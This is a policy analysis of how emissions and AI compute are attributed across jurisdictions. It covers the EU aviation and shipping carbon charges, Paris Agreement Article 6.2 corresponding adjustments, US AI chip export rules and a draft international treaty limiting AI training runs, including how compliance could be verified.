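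1. Each state has complete sovereignty over its own airspace, and no state may claim sovereignty over the high seas.
2. Most of a long-haul flight to Europe takes place outside EU airspace.
3. The directive makes the airline pay for the emissions of the whole flight.
4. The EU is therefore regulating what airlines do over other countries and the high seas, which it has no right to do.

In *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (case C-366/10, 2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. The directive applied only when a plane used an EU airport, not when it merely flew over Europe. At the airport, the plane was on a member state's territory and under the EU's full jurisdiction. The airline had chosen to fly a commercial route there, and the EU could attach conditions to that choice even if some of the pollution came from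 outside its territory. On this view, the duty arises in London, and the 81 tonnes emitted over Canada affect only how much the airline owes.

The airlines also relied on treaties, including the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. It prohibits charges that a state imposes solely for the right to enter or leave its territory, and exempts fuel already on board an arriving plane from customs duties. The Court never decided whether the directive breached these rules. Every member state had joined the Convention but the EU itself had not, so the Court held that it could not test EU law against it.

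The "Open Skies" agreement between the EU and the United States was more of a threat to the directive, because it does bind the EU and exempts fuel from taxes and charges. The Court held that the trading system is not a charge on fuel, because an airline's cost depends on how many free allowances it gets and the price of the others. An airline with allowances to spare could even make a profit. The Court also found the Kyoto Protocol's instruction to work through ICAO too imprecise for a company to enforce.

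The airlines lost on every point. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, called the judgment "very dismissive" of their case.

### Where the judgment is weak

Academic lawyers have been less satisfied with the reasoning. One complaint is that the Court avoided the Chicago Convention, the treaty that mattered most to other governments. If the directive did breach it, every member state would have had to break either EU law or an agreement with most of the world, and the judgment gave them no guidance on that conflict.

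The Court's answer on fuel is also weak. The price of an allowance varies, but an airline always needs about 3.15 more allowances for each extra tonne of fuel it burns. In 1999 the same Court had treated a Swedish tax on aircraft emissions as a tax on fuel for a similar reason.

Critics have focused mostly on the argument from choice. An airline has to land in Europe to serve it, and its decision to land does not show which conditions the EU may attach. If landing is enough to justify a charge on emissions over Canada, it might also justify European rules on the crew's pay or meals during those hours. The judgment has a limit, however, because the charge concerns the same flight that uses the airport. Applied to AI, this reasoning might let a state regulate a job that a foreign cluster runs for a customer on the state's territory, but it would be much harder to extend to the cloud company's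 other clusters.

If every country copied the EU, airlines would also pay for each international flight twice, in full at each end. The exemption for arriving flights could prevent this, but only if the EU accepted the other country's measures as good enough. The directive also contained no concession for airlines from poorer countries.

These objections weaken the judgment's reasoning more than its result. States have long set conditions for entry to their ports and airports, and carbon dioxide from a plane warms Europe as much when emitted over Canada as when emitted over Europe. But the judgment bound only the EU and its members, so it could not stop other governments from retaliating.

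### Retaliation

Some governments had begun opposing the scheme before the Court ruled. In October 2011 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to keep American airlines out of it. In early February 2012 China's aviation authority barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government approval.

Later that month, 23 countries, including the United States, China, India, Russia and Japan, signed a declaration in Moscow. It listed measures that each country could choose from, including barring its airlines from complying, bringing a formal dispute at ICAO, reopening air service agreements and imposing extra charges on European airlines.

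China could also put pressure on Europe more directly, through aircraft orders. In March 2012 the parent company of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, said that Beijing was holding up approval of orders worth about $12 billion. Airbus and several European airlines then argued against the law in a letter to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, warning of a trade conflict.

Most foreign airlines were meanwhile complying. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, only ten airlines had failed to report their 2011 emissions by May 2012, eight of them Chinese and two Indian. Complying was still easy, because reporting cost little and airlines did not have to surrender any allowances until the following spring.

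In November 2012 the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by exempting flights to and from countries outside Europe, saying this would give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. Two weeks later President Obama signed the US bill, although the proposed exemption left American airlines little to comply with. By then the bill allowed the transport secretary to bar them from complying if that was in the public interest.

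### The retreat became permanent

The exemption was supposed to last a year. In October 2013 the Commission proposed a compromise that would have charged only for the part of each flight in European airspace, or 20 of the 220 tonnes on the flight from San Francisco. This met the airlines' complaint about territory almost completely. But ICAO's members had voted down the same idea earlier that month, and EU governments and the European Parliament dropped it. Foreign governments evidently objected to Europe charging their airlines without their consent, as well as to the charges for emissions over their own territory and the high seas.

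EU lawmakers extended the exemption to 2016, then to 2023, and then to the end of 2026. The system now covers flights within the European Economic Area (EEA, made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and flights from there to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Brazzola estimates that it covers about 64 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from flights within Europe, and that including all flights leaving for other countries would add 80 million.

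The airline industry and its critics draw different lessons from 2012. IATA argues that it showed "the best results come from global solutions", and cites CORSIA as proof. But ICAO had discussed aviation emissions for 15 years with little result, then agreed to develop a global measure less than a year after the EU suspended its charge, and adopted CORSIA in 2016. The threat of a European charge probably helped, although nobody can know what ICAO would have done without it.

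### The 2026 proposal

The law that extended the exemption to 2026 also required the Commission to assess CORSIA by July of that year. The Commission found that ICAO had not strengthened the scheme and that participating states accounted for less than 70% of international aviation emissions. On 17 July it proposed to widen the EU ETS again, though much less than in 2008.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers "all flights departing from an airport situated in the EEA" and landing no more than 5,000 kilometres from the largest airport in the centre of the Union, which is Frankfurt. Istanbul, Riyadh and Dubai are within range, while airports in the United States, China, India and Brazil are not. The extension would run from 2029 to 2032. News reports disagreed about which flights the proposal covers. Euronews' *International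 flights set to pay carbon costs under EU's carbon market review* (2026) gets the direction wrong, referring to flights arriving in Europe from within 5,000 kilometres.

The proposal exempts flights to many of the least developed countries and small island states, and to airports that account for less than 15,000 tonnes a year from European departures. The draft article denies the exemption for longer flights to operators that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights, although Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) reads the proposal as exempting them. Most of these operators fly business jets. The Commission says the EU ETS should cover them because CORSIA does not.

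The official explanation for the 5,000 kilometres is that passengers on these routes could most easily avoid a charge by changing planes outside Europe. For example, a passenger's share of the emissions on a direct flight from Frankfurt to Bangkok is 0.7 tonnes. If they change in Istanbul, their share is 0.15 tonnes on the first flight and 0.6 on the second, which doesn't use an EU airport. The table shows the charge at €75 a tonne.

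| Flights the EU covers | Direct | Via Istanbul |
|---|---|---|
| Within Europe only, as now | €0 | €0 |
| All departures | €52.50 | €11.25 |
| Departures within 5,000 km of Frankfurt | €0 | €11.25 |

Charging for all departures would give the passenger a reason to change planes in Istanbul, which would slightly increase total emissions. The proposal removes that incentive but leaves the longest flights uncharged.

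Politics must have mattered too. Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*, reports that the Commission had considered covering all departures but met opposition. Brazzola points out that the limit leaves out the United States and China, where a full extension would do the most geopolitical harm. In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, T&E, a European group that campaigns for cleaner transport, also sees a lower risk of retaliation under the plan. It accepts the plan as a first step but wants all departures included from 2028.

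### Objections from ICAO, the Gulf and Türkiye

ICAO (2026) responded on the day of the proposal, warning that the plan would undermine CORSIA, fragment global efforts and create "the potential for double charging". The objection about double charging is the weakest, because the Commission would let airlines deduct what they spend on CORSIA from what they owe in Europe. Fragmentation is a more serious concern, since governments joined CORSIA partly to avoid a patchwork of regional charges.

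*European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* (Lampert, 2026) describes the dispute at an ICAO conference in Montreal that ended on 20 November. *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia opposed the extension with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt. They want CORSIA to remain the only emissions scheme for international flights, and Qatar asked ICAO to study the effects of the European plan. Türkiye warned that the cost could make its airlines less competitive.

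Türkiye's objection has some merit, even though Turkish Airlines and Lufthansa would pay the same on the same route. An airline that earns its money from connections through Istanbul would pay for the first leg of its passengers' trips, while a European competitor flying direct to Bangkok would pay nothing.

American airlines object as well, although the proposal would exempt their flights home. They may be thinking of 2032, when the Commission is due to assess CORSIA again and could propose either a return to covering only flights within Europe or the inclusion of all departures. American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead* (2026) puts the cost of full coverage at €9 billion a year or more for US airlines. This is hard to believe, because at €75 a tonne, the 80 million tonnes in Brazzola's estimate would cost all airlines combined €6 billion.

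The existing exemption expires on 31 December 2026, and EU institutions aim to agree on the wider reform only in the first quarter of 2027. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation groups, told the Commission in June that a lapse would automatically bring back the wider scope and predicted a stronger backlash than in 2012. The proposal would exempt the flights for 2027 and 2028. Airlines do not have to surrender allowances for 2027 until September 2028, so lawmakers could still close a short gap retroactively.

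### Why half a voyage caused less trouble

Since January 2024 the EU ETS has also covered large ships, whatever their flag. Shipping companies need allowances for all emissions on voyages between EU ports and for half the emissions on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. The EU phased this in, requiring allowances for 40% of the covered emissions in 2024, 70% in 2025 and all of them from 2026.

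A ship that burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel between Brazil and Rotterdam emits about 3,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The shipping company needs allowances for half of that, and these 1,550 allowances cost about €116,000 at €75 each. Like the 2012 rule for airlines, the shipping rule covers emissions in the middle of the Atlantic, on the same legal basis that the ship or plane stops in Europe.

As with other route-based rules, an extra stop can reduce the bill. If the ship unloads some cargo in North Africa and burns only 150 tonnes of fuel on the last leg, the number of allowances required falls to about 230. The EU doesn't count stops made only for fuel or supplies, or container ships' stops at certain nearby ports that mostly transfer containers between ships, such as Tanger Med in Morocco. The Commission can update the list of ports, and its 2026 proposal would add further safeguards.

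Some governments and shipowners complained about the shipping charge, but they issued nothing like the Moscow declaration, and no country appears to have barred its ships from complying. The 50% rule probably helped, because it leaves half of each voyage's emissions for the country at the other end, which could adopt the same rule without any emissions being charged twice. In 2012 the EU had charged airlines for the emissions from whole flights in both directions.

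Differences between the industries probably mattered more. Many governments own or protect a national airline, and every international route depends on an agreement between states, which a government can threaten to reopen. Merchant ships fly flags of convenience, and several of the largest container lines are European. The United States, which led the opposition to the airline charge, has few large merchant ships in international trade. China could hold up orders for Airbus planes, but Europe builds few cargo ships that Chinese companies could threaten not to buy. These reasons are inferences, since governments rarely explain why they did not retaliate.

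Sharing the revenue could also make a European charge easier for other countries to accept. Under the 2008 directive, the auction revenue went to EU governments. The 2026 proposal includes "ETS as a service", which would let a country outside the EU have the other half of a voyage's emissions priced through the European system and receive the revenue. For flights between that country and Europe, it would receive the revenue from half of the traffic.

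## How do two countries avoid claiming the same emission cut?

A government can meet part of its climate target by paying for an emission cut in another country. Switzerland has done this with electric buses in Bangkok. The buses replace diesel ones, which lowers the emissions in Thailand's territorial inventory. If Switzerland also subtracts those tonnes from its own total, both countries have claimed the same cut.

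Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement allows countries to trade emission cuts but requires both sides to make "corresponding adjustments". The seller adds the cut back to its emissions account, and the buyer subtracts it from its own. The climate convention's secretariat outlined much the same arrangement for traded electricity in 1996. A host state and a renter's state could in principle use it for rented compute.

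The Paris Agreement itself contains little more than the principle. UNFCCC's *Article 6 Decisions and Documentation* shows that governments could not agree on detailed rules in Katowice in 2018 or Madrid in 2019. They did so in Glasgow in 2021, and UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021) sets out the text, which became decision 2/CMA.3.

### Two entries for one cut

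Suppose a project lowers the seller's emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 million. The buyer emits 60 million tonnes and pays for the cut.

| Million tonnes | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Corresponding adjustment | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Adjusted account | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Account without the seller's entry | 90 | 50 | 140 |

Each country's account follows the same formula:

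adjusted emissions = actual emissions + cuts sold − cuts bought and used

The adjusted accounts add up to the 150 million tonnes that the two countries emitted. Without the seller's entry, they would add up to 140 million and omit 10 million tonnes of real emissions. The inventories still show 90 and 60 million tonnes, because the adjusted figures are used only to judge whether each country met its target.

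A missing entry would also allow extra emissions. If the seller's limit is 100 million tonnes and the buyer's is 50 million, both countries exactly meet their limits when the seller's entry is included. Without that entry, the seller would appear to be 10 million tonnes under its limit and could let its emissions rise to 100 million. Both accounts would still show compliance, although the two countries had emitted 160 million tonnes against a combined limit of 150 million.

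### How a sale works

Countries trade internationally transferred mitigation outcomes (ITMOs), each usually equal to one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Glasgow rules require an ITMO to be "real, verified, and additional". "Additional" normally means that the cut would not have happened without the sale. The cut must also have happened in 2021 or later. To take part, a country needs a climate target, a recent inventory, and a way to authorise and track ITMOs.

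A sale from one country to another then goes through four steps.

1. The seller's government authorises the use of the cut towards another country's target.
2. The cut passes to another country for the first time. After this "first transfer", the seller has to add the amount to its account for the year in which the cut happened.
3. The new owner may keep the ITMO or sell it on. Further sales change the owner's name in a registry but no country's emissions account.
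4. A country uses the ITMO towards its target and subtracts it from its account for that year. The cut and its use must fall within the same target period.

The two entries can therefore belong to different years. If the cut happens in 2026 and the buyer uses it in 2029, the combined accounts are 10 million tonnes too high for 2026 and 10 million too low for 2029, but correct for the whole period. If nobody uses the ITMO, the total stays too high, which does not harm the climate. The rules encourage countries to cancel some ITMOs so that global emissions fall by more than countries claim.

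Each participating country needs a registry to track its ITMOs, either its own or an international one that the secretariat is meant to provide. The country files an initial report, normally by the time it authorises a sale. It then submits a table of transactions by 15 April each year and a fuller account with its general climate report every two years. The secretariat compares the tables from both sides. If the seller reports 1,000 ITMOs sold and the buyer reports 1,200 received, the check should reveal the mismatch. Experts also review the initial and two-yearly reports and publish recommendations.

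### Targets that are harder to adjust

The example assumes that both countries have an emissions limit in tonnes for the years they trade, but countries choose the form of their own targets. Many have set a target for a single year, such as 2030. If only trades in that year counted, a buyer could do nothing until 2030, then buy a large number of ITMOs and appear to have met its target.

The Glasgow rules offer two methods for such targets. A country can set an emissions path or budget for the whole period and count each year's trades against it. Or it can average its trades over the years of the period and count that average in the target year. Under the second method, a buyer that acquires 10 million ITMOs over a ten-year period ending in 2030 can subtract only 1 million in 2030.

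Averaging can fail when trades vary from year to year. Suppose the seller makes the whole cut of 10 million tonnes in 2030 and sells all of it. Its inventory for 2030 falls by 10 million tonnes, but under averaging it adds back only 1 million that year. A buyer that uses a budget for the whole period subtracts all 10 million, so both countries claim the other 9 million. The rules require adjustments to be representative, but governments meeting in Glasgow postponed deciding how to test this. A review starting in 2028 will consider a single method for the years from 2031.

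A country may also set its target in something other than tonnes, such as megawatts of solar power. The seller then subtracts what it sells and the buyer adds it, the reverse of the rule for tonnes, because a higher number is better. If a seller with 1,000 megawatts sells 100 to a buyer with 400, the seller counts 900 and the buyer counts 500. Both also have to explain how they convert megawatts into tonnes. If a country's first target consists of policies without numbers, the country has to adjust the emissions of the sectors that the sale and those policies affect.

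Some countries that sell emission cuts have targets that cover only part of their economy. Suppose a country's target covers energy but not forests, and it sells 10 million tonnes of forest cuts. Its energy account never included the forests, so strictly speaking there is no double claim to correct. The seller must still add the 10 million tonnes to that account, so energy emissions of 90 million tonnes count as 100 million. This rule is severe, but without it a government could profit from leaving sectors out of its target, because it could sell their cuts without making the target harder to meet.

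### Airlines and withdrawn permissions

An airline that buys credits for CORSIA has no national account, so only the selling country makes an entry. When the airline pays the German power company to emit 100 tonnes less, Germany adds the 100 tonnes back to its own account, so only the airline claims the cut.

The seller's government chooses whether an airline credit counts as first transferred when it is authorised, when it is issued, or when it is used or cancelled. If it chooses the last option, it has to find out what a foreign airline did with the credit, perhaps years later, to know that it must make an entry.

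Governments failed to agree on further guidance in Dubai in 2023 but settled several such questions in Baku in 2024. Under the decision in the UNFCCC's record of that session, a government that chooses a later event must have a reliable way to learn that it has happened. If a credit is authorised for both countries and airlines, the earlier of the two possible first transfers counts. An authorisation must also state which uses it covers, how long it lasts and how the government may change it.

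A later change to an authorisation does not normally affect cuts that have already had their first transfer. Suppose a government authorises 10 million tonnes, transfers 4 million and then loses an election. Its successor may be able to withdraw authorisation for the remaining 6 million if the original terms allow it, but can do so for the 4 million only if those terms specifically provided for that. Airlines are more exposed where the first transfer happens only when a credit is used, because an airline could pay for a credit and hold it for years without this protection.

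The Baku decision is weaker on disclosure and enforcement. An authorisation must name the countries or companies involved only "if known", which Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024) calls a setback for transparency. The secretariat publishes the result of each automatic check, and expert reviewers can label an inconsistency significant or persistent and contact the agreement's compliance committee. But the decision only "requests" countries not to count ITMOs that fail the check towards their targets, and it gives neither the secretariat nor the reviewers the power to cancel a sale.

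### The trades so far

Thailand made the first transfer to Switzerland at the start of 2024, with about 1,900 tonnes from the Bangkok buses. Ghana followed in 2025 with nearly 12,000 tonnes from cleaner cookstoves. Together these transfers equal about 0.03% of Switzerland's annual emissions.

Governments have prepared for far more trade than this. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, on the 2025 Belém conference, counts 39 cooperative schemes and 24 authorisations by 14 countries as of 15 November 2025. Sixteen countries had filed initial reports, but only four had filed annual data and one had filed its biennial information. The automatic check needs data from both countries in a trade, so it would have had little to compare for most of these schemes.

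Expert reviewers finished their first round of reviews in 2025 and found inconsistencies with the rules. The Belém conference urged countries to address these inconsistencies. A draft of the decision, UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches* (2025), asked countries to be more open about how they track ITMOs, which adjustment method they use and how they ensure that the cuts are sound. It also said that cuts that have not happened yet do not count as ITMOs. Neither passage is in the final decision. Negotiators may have thought the second was redundant because the Glasgow rules already require cuts to be real and verified.

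The system is also short of money. In the Belém decision, governments expressed concern about the state of the registries and databases and about an $8.0 million shortfall for 2024–2025. They estimated that the work needs $14.1 million for the following two years, and asked for a proposal on stable funding in time for COP31, the climate conference in November 2026. At the preparatory talks in June, they were still debating where the secretariat should get the information for a note on its budget, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

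Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on an overall "pact" at COP31 in Antalya. They did agree on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of these moves the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement.

This gives the fund an income from carbon markets. Sustainability Online's *Adaptation Fund announces new sources of finance from carbon markets* (2026) explains that the fund will receive a mandatory 5% share of the credits issued under Article 6.4, a separate system in which a UN body supervises projects and issues the credits. Contributions from Article 6.2 trades are voluntary. The fund would receive 50,000 credits from a project that issues 1 million under Article 6.4, but might receive nothing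 from an equally large sale under Article 6.2. The fund's chair also said countries had announced new purchase agreements at the conference.

Governments did not agree on guidance about the features of national targets. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the subject moves automatically to the next conference's agenda. Guidance that led more countries to set yearly limits in tonnes would remove many of the averaging and conversion difficulties.

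### Correct entries for a cut that never happened

Corresponding adjustments can show that two countries did not claim the same tonnes, but not that those emissions were avoided. Suppose the seller's emissions would have been 94 million tonnes without the project, not 100 million. The project then cut only 4 million tonnes, but the seller still sells 10 million. The table shows the results with a buyer's limit of 50 million tonnes and a seller's limit that is either loose (110 million) or tight (94 million).

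| Million tonnes | No sale | Sale, seller's limit 110 | Sale, seller's limit 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's actual emissions | 94 | 90 | 84 |
| Buyer's actual emissions | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Total emitted | 144 | 150 | 144 |
| Seller's adjusted account | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Buyer's adjusted account | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The accounts balance in every case. With the loose limit, the seller gives up nothing it needed, and the two countries together emit 6 million tonnes more than they would have without the trade. With the tight limit, the seller must cut another 6 million tonnes to replace the cuts that did not exist. The entries therefore prevent false cuts from raising emissions only if the seller has a demanding target and meets it. The Paris Agreement guarantees neither, because countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

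Expert review does little to close the gap. *Compliance with Article 6.2 reporting requirements* (2026) describes the review's purpose as finding inconsistencies with the reporting guidance. The Glasgow rules call for cautious estimates of what emissions would have been without a project, but each country describes its own estimate, and it could report an inflated one and still follow the reporting guidance. A country can also issue its cuts as units through a registry service that the secretariat provides, but under the Baku decision this service does not endorse the units' quality.

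Guyana's plan to sell forest credits to airlines is a large test of these rules. In *Article 6 recommendations for SBSTA 60*, the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2024) objects to the authorisation of up to 21 million ITMOs a year. It argues that the plan largely rewards Guyana for avoiding emissions that might otherwise have occurred, which Article 6.2 does not currently permit. This objection would remain even if Guyana made every accounting entry correctly. The group also doubts whether reviewers could stop the sales.

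Central supervision by the UN has not ended such disputes. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that more than 130 organisations want the UN supervisory body to suspend the first credits it approved, which come from a cookstove project in Myanmar. They cite concerns about verification and human rights, and demand an independent investigation. Their appeal doesn't prove that the project overstated its cuts.

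### Selling cuts that the seller needs

A country can also lose money by selling a real emission cut. Suppose it would emit 100 million tonnes and has a limit of 95 million. It can cut 10 million tonnes at $10 a tonne, but any further cuts cost $50 a tonne. If it makes only the 5 million tonnes of cuts it needs, it spends $50 million.

If it instead sells all 10 million cheap cuts at $20 each, it makes a profit of $100 million. But its adjusted account is still 100 million tonnes, so it has to cut another 5 million tonnes at $50 each, for $250 million. Its net cost is $150 million, three times what it would have paid without selling anything. Its best choice would be to sell 5 million and keep 5 million, because the $50 million profit would pay for the cuts it kept.

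A government may not know its future costs this well, and the one that receives the money may be out of office when the target falls due. The seller could also miss its target. Its adjusted account would then record the shortfall correctly, but nobody would have made the missing cuts. The Glasgow rules require participation to contribute to a country's own target, but largely leave each government to judge how much it can sell and still meet that target.

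## How have AI chip rules and proposals counted compute so far?

Corresponding adjustments need two national accounts, and no government keeps one for AI compute. But the United States already limits which countries and companies can get AI chips, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would limit how anyone uses them. Anyone writing such rules has to decide which state a chip belongs to, even if the rules never mention attribution.

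US rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing a TPP limit by 15,824 converts it into H100-equivalents.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the nearest thing so far to a set of national compute quotas. The bureau, which runs US export controls, issued this worldwide system of chip licences in January 2025.

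Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained the system on a podcast, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The United States and 18 allies could import chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could import none. Most of the world fell in between, and a company that wanted to build there had three options:

- It could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year with little more than a notification to BIS.
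- It could apply for an ordinary licence, in which case the chips used up part of the host country's cap of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027.
- It could become a "verified end user", which meant meeting security requirements and accounting for its chips twice a year.

The last option depended on where the company was headquartered. A company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could get "universal" status, which let it build throughout the middle group with a single approval. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, could get only "national" status, which required a separate approval and set a separate limit for each country.

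Universal status limited where a company could place its chips. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with 1 million H100-equivalents, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

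Those 70,000 would not have counted against the Emirates' cap. Four US companies of that size could have installed 280,000 H100-equivalents there, and the country could still have imported its own 50,000. If Microsoft and G42 had built identical clusters there side by side, G42's would have counted against the country's limit and Microsoft's against Microsoft's own limit. The country's cap therefore applied only to companies without universal status. Companies with that status could install more abroad as they grew, because their limits were percentages.

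The rule mostly did not account for who used the chips. Heim pointed out that a Chinese company could still rent them remotely. There was at least one exception. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in allied countries had to promise for certain sales not to transfer the chips outside the allied group, and renting them out over the cloud counted as a transfer.

### The year of the Malaysian subsidiaries

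In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. This decision created an attribution problem. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company itself was located. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its own licence system, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

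Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought chips without licences for about a year. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report in which a source in the chip supply chain puts the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. BIS maintains that the licence requirement had applied since 2023. The same sale could therefore be an unlawful sale to China or an ordinary sale to Malaysia, depending on whether one clause was still in force.

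A rule from January 2026 treats Chinese companies differently at home and abroad. BIS began to consider exports of some less powerful chips to China case by case, but according to the Federal Register (2026) it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. On paper, Tencent would have a better chance of getting a licence for one of these chips in Shenzhen than in Jakarta. The rule also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the maker's US sales, according to the law firm Finnegan (2026). If a maker has shipped 400,000 of a chip to American customers, it can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

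### Renting instead of buying

For years BIS did not regulate rented computation. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption, but still by controlling the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster notes that a later change of use counts too, so an operator that bought chips for European customers would need a licence before switching them to a large Chinese customer.

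The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. The 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord total roughly 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. If ByteDance was renting most of them when the rule came out, Nscale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ByteDance might try to rely on it, since TikTok is built around such a system. The purpose of the computation would then matter as well as the renter's nationality.

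The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that an operator has linked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without exceeding the threshold at any of them, provided those sites had no other large customers from embargoed countries. The rule sets no total limit for China, so nobody has to add up the chips rented across the ten sites.

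BIS also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a risk of diversion there. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. As under the Diffusion Rule, the licence requirement depends on where the chips are going, though the owner's nationality can exempt them.

Congress has considered a more direct method, the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access itself as well as exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on its version by 30 July, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by Freshfields, which thought the bill might pass as part of the annual defence act. The bill defines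 remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item located elsewhere, but leaves BIS to decide which countries, chips and customers to restrict. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

### A treaty with limits on training

The rules above are all one country's rules for its own technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that thinks AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. The treaty restricts training runs, the computations that create or modify a model,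 based on their total number of operations.

| Size of training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

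To enforce these limits, the coalition would monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have fast enough connections or work on a job together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone could therefore exceed the lower threshold with unmonitored chips, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical.

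The draft makes each state responsible for covered clusters "within their jurisdiction". Within 120 days, the state would have to move them all into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. Private owners could keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger data centre and use it remotely. In practice this is territorial accounting, because Norway would register Glomfjord regardless of who owned or rented it.

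The limits on training reach further, because each state would have to stop any "entity within its jurisdiction" from carrying out a banned run. Under the nationality principle, that could include its own companies abroad. Norway, Britain and China might all have a duty to stop a banned run that ByteDance started at Glomfjord, Norway. This overlap is useful under a ban, because a second government can act if the first does not. It would become double counting only if the treaty gave each state a budget of operations, which the draft does not do. A state could host ten million chips and still comply, as long as inspectors could verify that nobody was using them for prohibited work. The only limit on total supply is an option to restrict the world's annual chip production, and the draft has no formula for dividing that production between countries.

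States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips from members, but they could rent them. Scher and colleagues accept such rentals because the chips would stay under monitoring in a member state, though they mention a ban as a possible later step. The host state would thus be entirely responsible for a non-member's use of the chips.

### Finding a violation and finding who committed it

Inspectors would need a way to check what the chips had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into confirming that the declared uses of large clusters are true and confirming that nothing is missing. It describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical, using security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on national intelligence agencies,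 whistleblowers and interviews with staff, and could begin fairly soon. The technical methods need much more research, and until then a determined state could probably get around them.

Power meters would allow a check on declared computing jobs, a bit like comparing a country's fuel supply with surveys of what each sector burned. A cluster the size of Glomfjord, running at 40% of its top speed, performs about 10^25 operations in a month. If the declared jobs add up to only 8 × 10^24, the undeclared 2 × 10^24 would be enough for a banned training run.

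The gap would show that someone had hidden something, but not who. Nscale might have falsified its records, or ByteDance might have told Nscale that it was only running a finished model. Scher and colleagues list declarations by the cluster's operator as one possible source of evidence, so suspicion might fall on the operator first. But the draft prohibits states from letting anyone "conduct" a banned run, and it defines a training run without defining who conducts one on rented chips. If the cloud provider does, Norway or Britain is in breach, but if the customer does, China may be in breach as well, or instead.

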